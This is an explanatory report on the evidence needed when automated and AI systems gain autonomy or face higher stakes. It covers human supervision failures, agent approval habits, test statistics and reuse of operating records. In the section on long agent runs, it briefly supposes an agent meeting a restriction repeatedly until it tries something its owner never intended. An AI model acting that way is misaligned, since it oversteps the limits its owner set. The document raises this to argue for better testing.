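All three groups looked equally competent when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested the software with its most senior staff would therefore overestimate how many errors junior staff would catch. The radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting, so the percentages may not apply to a clinic, but the gap between the two columns is too large to dismiss.

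People also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer or the system seems steadier. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several tasks at once and left one of them, monitoring an engine, to an automated system. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

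The two factors in the supervision formula are not independent, because supervisors tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If a developer reduces a system's error rate to a tenth and the supervisor consequently misses four times as large a share of the errors, the harm rate falls by a factor of only 2.5. Testers often plant extra errors to get enough data, but frequent errors keep the supervisor alert, so the measured catch rate is probably too high for ordinary use. Testers would do better to plant a few errors among many hours of routine work, although this makes the test slower and more expensive.

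Even an alert person may need too long to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels almost 800 metres in 26 seconds. An average handover time would be of little use to an authority, since the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

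A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 combined several of these problems. An Uber test car under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier changed the human role by reducing the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

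### Two cases where the assumed supervisor failed

Two fatal histories from aviation and air defence involve systems whose designers relied on a person to correct errors within seconds.

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to improve handling. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave to the US regulator still used the 0.6-degree limit. The analysis also failed to account for MCAS activating again each time the pilots corrected it, which could move the stabiliser much more than 2.5 degrees in total.

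Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within a few seconds. But a congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents the sensor fault set off several other alarms, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid warnings that the test pilots had not faced.

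Boeing let MCAS do more without the pilots while still relying on an untested assumption about how quickly they would undo its actions. MCAS was not AI, and its worst design fault was arguably that a single faulty sensor could trigger it, but the case still shows why an approving body should count a larger permitted action as a higher level of autonomy, even if the person keeps the same job and switches. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents, distinguishing whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility matters because a supervisor who notices an error late can help only if the action can still be undone.

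The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms.

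The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile that the batteries engaged. If each sortie passed one battery and the software misclassified one friendly aircraft in 4,000 as a missile, about half of its missile warnings would be false. A crew that had practised mostly against real threats would have had little reason to expect so many false warnings.

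The Department of Defense cites missile defence as a case where having a human present may not provide human judgement, because operators may have too little time, or may blindly trust or distrust the system. The losses suggest that an authority should not count an operator as a safeguard until testers have measured how many false alarms the operator rejects when alarms arrive at the speed, and in the mix of real and false, expected in use. They don't show that fully automatic operation would have been any better, since the software made the original mistake.

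### AI agents that act for longer

The user of an AI agent can often change its level of autonomy with one setting, whereas changing that of a weapon or an aircraft normally takes engineering work or a formal decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.

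These users seem to move from Feng and colleagues' approver level towards the observer level, and to rely on stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, but the figures don't show whether they catch as large a share of errors as when they approved every step. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which alone would raise the number of interruptions. In any case, evidence that a developer collected from users who approved each action covers only some of the product's actual use.

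Requiring a user to approve each step may also be weak supervision. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. But a user who has clicked "yes" a hundred times may well stop reading the requests, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep such approvals from becoming meaningless. Testers could check whether users are still reading by including a few requests that a careful user would refuse, as in the radiology experiment.

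The quality of the work that a human reviewer stops also matters. In METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. If a programmer reviews every change, the unacceptable ones mostly waste time, but if the agent can add its own changes to a product, they reach customers. The same test score would then be consistent with very different harm rates at the two levels of autonomy.

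Greater autonomy also tends to mean longer runs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A hundred one-hour tests are as informative as a single 100-hour run about problems that are equally likely in every hour. If an expired password has a 1% chance per hour of blocking the agent, the hundred tests and the single run each have a 63% chance of including at least one such case.

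Short tests can miss problems that take time to develop. An agent may build on an earlier mistake, lose track of an early instruction, or meet the same restriction repeatedly until it tries something its owner never intended. If such situations arise only after five hours of continuous work, a thousand one-hour tests will contain none of them. A person who checked the work every hour might have corrected the mistake or restated the instruction, so removing those checks both lengthens the run and creates conditions that the old tests lacked. Evidence about a ten-hour run therefore requires some test runs of at least ten hours without human help. Testers should also record what restrictions the agent met and how it responded, even in runs where it completed the task.

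Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators measure autonomy separately from capability, using tests in which a user can work with the agent. A developer could run the same tasks with a user who approves every step, one who only answers questions, and one who only watches, then compare the harm in each version to estimate how much each form of supervision prevents. The estimates would be most useful if the test users resembled customers, because the developer's own engineers know the agent's weaknesses and would probably catch more problems than a new customer would.

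### A proposed change in US targeting

The US military has described a similar change in autonomy for choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without making it public. The document says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a proposal and does not approve any particular system. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

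Current policy would not necessarily prevent the change. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes it harder to tell when a system has changed category.

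Results from the current arrangement would be weak evidence of how the proposed one would perform. When a person initiates each action, that person may reject the software's bad suggestions, and the rejected suggestions don't appear in the record of strikes. Under the proposed arrangement, a monitor would have to notice bad suggestions and intervene in time. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output, but it also says that AI is expected to increase the tempo of operations, which would leave the monitor less time for each decision. Before making the change, the military would need to log the AI-suggested targets that people now reject and establish afterwards what was really there. It would then need to test how many of those targets a monitor would still reject at the higher tempo.

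## Consequence class and the amount of evidence

A system may need more evidence because its failures would now do more harm, even if its task, surroundings and operator have not changed. The amount of extra evidence depends on how rare those failures have to be. For the most dangerous uses, no feasible amount of testing is enough by itself.

### Consequence, probability and risk

Consequence is how much harm a failure causes, probability is how often failures occur, and risk combines the two. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), adds exposure, which grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run.

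Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery robot stalls once in every 10,000 crossings. On a quiet street, a stall holds up a car for a minute, but on a railway crossing it could derail a train. The highest tolerable stall rate would therefore be far lower on the railway, even if the robot is equally likely to stall in both places. The number of robots also matters. One robot that makes ten crossings a day stalls about once in three years, but a thousand such robots together stall about once a day, so an authority that accepted the risk from one robot on trial has not accepted the risk from a thousand.

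Exposure also explains some targets that look extremely strict. In civil aviation, a critical system must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that at this rate, one type of critical system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the fleet's overall risk is higher.

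### Integrity and assurance levels

Engineers use graded levels to decide how much evidence a given severity requires. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level based on how much a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, must reduce the risk of a hazard.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. These depend on how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. A fault gets level D if it could kill, it matters in everyday driving, and more than 10% of drivers could not avoid the harm. If at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, the same fault gets level B. Removing the driver can therefore raise an unchanged fault from B to D.

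In aviation, engineers classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and that classification determines the development assurance level, from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic).

| Scheme | Level | Target: fewer than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (IEC 61508, continuous operation) | SIL 1 | 100,000 hours |
| | SIL 2 | 1 million hours |
| | SIL 3 | 10 million hours |
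| | SIL 4 | 100 million hours |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262, random hardware faults) | ASIL B and C | 10 million hours |
| | ASIL D | 100 million hours |
| Large aircraft | C (major) | 100,000 flight hours |
| | B (hazardous) | 10 million flight hours |
| | A (catastrophic) | 1 billion flight hours |

For safety functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 sets targets per demand instead. They range from fewer than one failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 to fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

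These figures mostly don't apply to software errors. The targets in ISO 26262 cover random hardware faults, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation figure excludes software faults. Instead, software developers have to follow stricter practices at higher levels. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

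A level therefore indicates how carefully the developers worked, not how often the software fails. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability they could claim from following the practices for a given SIL. More test runs may not help an owner who moves software to a higher level, because the missing evidence concerns how the developers wrote the software.

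### How long a failure-free record must be

The calculation for a failure-free record starts from the chance that a bad system passes. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to make this probability at most 5%. In general,

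n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For small *p*, this is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% record at one hour per trial, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.4 years |
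| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Suppose a system has completed 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so, so the record is good evidence that the rate is lower. Now suppose the owner wants to use the system where the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000. A system that just meets this target would complete 3,000 trials without a failure 97% of the time, but a system ten times worse would do so 74% of the time, so the record hardly distinguishes the two. A record that was long enough for the old consequence class is therefore far too short for the new one, even though the system has not changed.

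A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would nearly always fail the 2,995-trial test, and a system needs a rate of about 1 in 13,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. Testers can allow one failure and still support the same claim if they plan a longer test of about 4,740 trials. They should set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because a tester who extends the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence.

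The formula also assumes that the trials represent the intended use. Ten thousand video frames from one drone flight are not 10,000 independent trials, because a person hidden by a branch in one frame is probably hidden in the next.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate.

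Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after seeing software run for some time without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* after *t*₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Even odds on a billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

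Developers can fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but testing finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test data of a military command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

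A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only operational evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures. This is a bigger problem for learned systems, because retraining a neural network to correct one error can change its responses to many other inputs. A developer who retrains every month may never build up a long operating record for any one version.

Neither argument sets a fixed limit for all software. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected the hard limits that others had attributed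 to them and noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible.

Image recognition software can process three million photographs in a day or two, but someone must collect independent, representative photographs and know the right answer for each. If one in 1,000 of these reference answers is wrong, the test can't support a claimed error rate of one in a million.

### Miles needed and miles driven

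*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how far the cars would have to drive to support three claims, and how long a fleet of 100 would take, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
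|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before releasing them. They considered even their estimates of the required test distances optimistic, because people underreport crashes and human driving changes over time. The US traffic death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

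By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million the table requires if nobody dies. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes such cases. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's miles also come from several software versions and selected cities, while the human rate covers all US roads. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo still lacks enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

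The evidence about less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate is 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 59% and 75%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

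The figures also varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. An authority could reasonably accept the overall record as evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. But the record can't yet establish how often the cars kill people, and most of it was collected after the approval it would have had to support.

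### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

Engineers have long used redundancy to compensate for unreliable parts. If three separately written programs vote on each output, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. If the failures are not independent, the system could fail almost as often as a single program.

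Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so different teams make mistakes on the same ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence that diversity increases reliability somewhat over a single version.

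Suppose the ski resort adds a second detector to its drone, and each detector misses 8% of victims. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss only 0.64%. But if 5% of victims lie too deep for either detector, the pair misses at least 5%. Networks trained on similar data are particularly likely to share such gaps. A vote among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks would probably still have done badly on pixelated photographs. Redundancy is more useful for learned systems if the second channel works differently, for instance by detecting a radio beacon instead of analysing an image. Even then, testers have to measure how often both channels fail on the same victim.

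Formal proof replaces some testing. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program satisfies it for every permitted input. A NASA page argues that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods, the most rigorous available, because the reliability these systems require is too high to measure. Littlewood and Strigini object that proofs can contain errors, and that they concern a description of the system and its surroundings that may not match reality. For example, Ariane 5's guidance software could have satisfied a specification that omitted the rocket's trajectory.

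The main obstacle to formally proving that a learned system is correct is the specification. Nobody can write a formal definition of what a half-hidden person looks like from above. Dstl points out that training data partly replace written requirements, which makes it harder to trace each part of the system back to what users need. Proof does work for narrower properties. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions and have only five numerical inputs each.

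It also works for conventional software built around a network. A drone's developer could prove that a simple controller never lets the drone descend below 30 metres, whatever the network recommends, provided the altimeter is right. *Design for validation*, a paper on flight control systems, recommends this general approach of designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can determine accurately. A minimum height prevents collisions with people on the ground but doesn't help the drone find them.

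Evidence about the development process is weaker than it may appear. Suppose a company has used one method for ten products and all ten met their reliability targets. For someone who starts with no opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, or about an 8% chance of missing it. This calculation applies only if the products are similar, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. The inference is weaker still for learned systems, because even networks produced by the same training procedure can differ. Process records can still support more modest claims, such as that the delivered model is the one that was tested and that its test photographs were not in the training data.

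Strong prior knowledge can shorten a test, and an applicant may draw that knowledge from earlier records if they come from a sufficiently similar use. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to demonstrate a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing. Engineers may have grounds for such a belief about a battery, because they understand its chemistry and can test it under stress. They rarely have such grounds for a neural network, because there is no comparable theory of which inputs will cause errors.

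Several sources of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining them would often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the most demanding targets. For learned systems, it seems sensible to rely on separate channels and proven limits for the rarest and worst failures, and to use statistical tests for claims of perhaps one failure in thousands of trials.

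### Grading by influence and consequence

How reliable the AI system must be depends on the severity of a wrong decision and on how much other evidence, if any, contributes to the decision. Some newer schemes grade this contribution separately from severity.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 in 2018 for computer models used with medical devices, such as simulations of the stresses on an artificial heart valve. The applicant states the question and the model's role in answering it, then grades model influence (how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). Together these make up the model risk, which determines how thoroughly the applicant must check the software, its inputs and its agreement with experiments.

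The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same idea to AI in draft guidance of January 2025, which covers models that produce information for regulatory decisions about drugs. The applicant defines the question and the model's context of use, and assesses the model's risk. The applicant then plans and runs the tests, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for that use.

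In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which patients need monitoring in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In another case, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. An error could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures sample vials from each batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium. An applicant whose evidence falls short may strengthen the tests or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence.

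In European aviation guidance, the objectives that a developer must meet depend on both the role of the AI and the assurance level, which reflects how critical the function is. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that works in a team with a person (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). The paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications that build on this work.

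These schemes help an authority see why evidence for an advisory use may not support a use in which the system decides alone. But grades such as "medium" and "high" don't convert into a number of trials, so the authority still has to choose a tolerable failure rate. A model's influence can grow without any change to the software. A hospital may describe a model as one source among several, while busy doctors increasingly follow its suggestions, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiment. The authority should grade the model's influence by how often people change their decisions to match its output, especially when the output is wrong.

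At the ski resort, the consequence class is higher, and so is the drone's influence, because no ground team would search after the drone. Suppose the authority tolerates at most one missed victim in 100. The resort would need 299 staged burials without a miss, and a drone that misses 8% of people in woodland has almost no chance of achieving that under snow.

The resort could reduce the drone's influence by sending dogs and a probe team after every flight. If they found 90% of the victims the drone missed, the combined miss rate would fall from 8% to 0.8%. The resort would have to test that 90% figure on victims the drone has missed, since those are probably the deepest buried and the hardest for anyone to find.

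## The claim that the new use is no worse than the old

Long failure-free records are expensive to produce, so owners who have one try to keep relying on it when they change how they use a system. They often argue that the new use is no worse than the old, meaning that the system will fail no more often than before. This claim only compares the two failure rates, so an owner can make it without knowing either.

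Sometimes simple arithmetic supports the claim. In the invented figures for the drone's aborted flights, the failure rate was about 0.3% with fog on 5% of flights. A rescue service in a drier valley, with fog on 2% of flights, would expect about 0.18%. The claim is true if fog and clear air are no harder for the drone there and the valley has no new conditions, such as snow. An authority might reasonably think both likely but not certain, and would have to decide how many of the old flights to count.

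### Versions of the claim

Several industries have their own name for the argument:

| Name | Field | What the applicant compares |
|---|---|---|
| Proven in use | Industrial equipment and road vehicles | A component's new use with its record in earlier use |
| Product service history | Aviation software | Existing software's new use with its record in service |
| Globally at least equivalent | Rail | A changed system with the system before the change |
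| Substantial equivalence | US medical devices | A new device with one already on the market |

IEC 61508 defines "proven in use" as a demonstration that dangerous systematic faults in a component are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the component to reach its required integrity level (quoted in *Assurance of System Safety*, 2019). Systematic faults are built into a design and cause the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. ISO 26262 has a similar provision for road vehicles. In aviation, a good service history can replace some of the evidence about how developers wrote the software.

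Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite French railway law, which requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before, and the US rules on medical devices. They were surprised that nobody seemed to have expressed these ideas mathematically or studied what they imply for an assessment.

The versions of this claim differ in how much may change. A component proven in use has to stay the same, whereas substantial equivalence can connect two devices from different manufacturers, so the old record may not describe the new device at all. All the versions also depend on the standard of comparison, because a new system can be no worse than a dangerous old one and still be dangerous.

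### The conditions for proven in use

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

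The strict rule is especially inconvenient for systems that learn. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the compiled software and the processor must be exactly the same as in the old use, which must have a record of, for example, a year or longer. Developers therefore can't claim the old record after they retrain a model to improve it or move it to a newer chip.

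*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure as the minimum for a claim at SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for the two highest levels. Schäbe and Braband would usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix, so a developer who updates a model every month would need about 420 copies running day and night to collect 300,000 hours on one version.

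Schäbe and Braband also derive the conditions under which a record of use is a valid statistical sample. The old and new environments must be similar, and the old one must be typical of the component's use. Someone must be able to observe every failure and must record it, along with all the time in use and any time out of service. The drone's 40 real searches might not meet the condition that every failure be observable, because if the drone flew over a missing person whom nobody ever found, the rescue services would not know it had failed.

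### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had reused software that had a good record on earlier machines. But those machines had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that could block a dangerous dose even if the software failed. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

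An interlock, like an attentive supervisor, makes harm rare without reducing the number of errors. The old machines' record was therefore evidence for the software and the interlocks together. To claim that the software would be no less safe in the new machine, the manufacturer would have needed to know how often software errors had triggered the interlocks.

Schäbe and Braband examine what safety claim the Therac-25's own record could have supported. The details of its use are not available, so they assume 20 machine-years of operation with 20 patients a day, or about 100,000 treatments. They suppose that half of these took place before the first incident in June 1985 and count each treatment as an hour. That gives 50,000 hours without an incident, a sixth of the minimum for SIL 1, so the record before the first overdose was too short to support even the weakest claim.

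One of the faults makes the record look even weaker. It appeared only if the operator typed a particular unusual sequence within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to work that fast. The machine could therefore become more dangerous in the same clinic, with the same software, because its staff became more skilled. Early treatments by slower operators were weak evidence about later treatments by faster ones. In the other fault, the software kept increasing a number that it used to decide whether to run safety checks. The number occasionally overflowed to zero, and the software then skipped the checks.

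### When the old tests had a different mix

An owner who knows the new mix of conditions may not need to claim that it is no worse. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate an upper limit on the failure rate when a system has passed all its tests but will meet a different mix in use. They had in mind the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. At 95% confidence, and with at least a few tests in each class of demand, the limit is approximately

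3 × the largest value of (share of a class in use ÷ number of clean tests in that class)

If the mix of demands in use matches the mix in the tests, this reduces to the 3/*n* rule for a failure-free record. In the paper's example, a system passed 3,000 tests, only six of which came from the rarest class of demand. If the mix matches, the system's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class instead rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, a more exact calculation gives a limit of 4%, about 40 times as high.

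Adding 300 tests in the rarest class lowers that limit to about 1 in 450. Adding 300 in each of the five classes, which increases the original total by half, keeps the limit at about 1 in 1,000 as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points. An owner who expects to move a system later could therefore run these extra tests at the start.

Like any reweighting, this works only if the failure rate within each class stays the same and someone knows the new mix, or at least how far it might differ from the old one. If the environment may have changed in ways that nobody has listed, the owner has only a general belief that the new use is probably no worse.

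### Giving partial credit for an old record

Littlewood and colleagues studied how much assurance such a belief gives when a new system replaces an old one in the same environment, and noted that the same mathematics applies to one system in two environments. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could still be as high as 11%, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad it might be if the claim is false, and it could fail every time.

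Ten clean tests of the new system reduce the worst case from 11% to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. Further tests can't reduce it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not ruled out a new system whose reliability exactly equals the limit for the old one. In this example, a few new tests lower the worst case far more than a little extra confidence in the claim does, which seems a good reason to run them first.

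Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's estimates as a cautious starting point and updating them with new tests can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Where the old system might have been terrible, the new one might be mediocre. A mediocre system survives tests for longer than a terrible one, so passing them does less to rule it out.

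Salako and colleagues extended the method to cases where both settings have clean records. In one of their examples, an assessor is 90% sure that a driverless car causes fatal crashes at no more than a hundredth of the human rate. With no record from elsewhere, the car would need 75.5 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If it has already driven 460 million miles without one in another city, and the assessor is 95% sure that the new city is no worse, their formula requires only about 17 million miles in the new city.

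### A car that drives in winter and then in summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this approach to a driverless car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. A failure here is a failure in one scenario, a short sequence of events in traffic. Neither the winter nor the summer failure rate is known. The assessor states three beliefs before looking at the driving record:

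- with 80% confidence, the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
- with 80% confidence, the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
- with 90% confidence, the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

These three statements are consistent with many priors, which are more detailed sets of beliefs the assessor could hold before seeing the driving record. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor chooses one prior and updates it with the driving record. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead considers every prior that fits the statements and calculates, for each one, how confident to be after seeing the record that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor then reports the lowest of these confidences, so nobody can raise the result by choosing a convenient prior.

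The update gives more weight to possibilities under which the record was likely. If the winter rate is *a* and the summer rate is *b*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − a)^(winter scenarios) × (1 − b)^(summer scenarios)

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence rises from 84.4% with no winter record to about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, and levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one.

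The reported percentages do not seem to follow from the three stated beliefs. The table shows one prior that satisfies all three beliefs, and how a clean record of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios changes it.

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Belief before | Chance of a clean record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 88.7% | 84.7% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30.1% | 4.1% |
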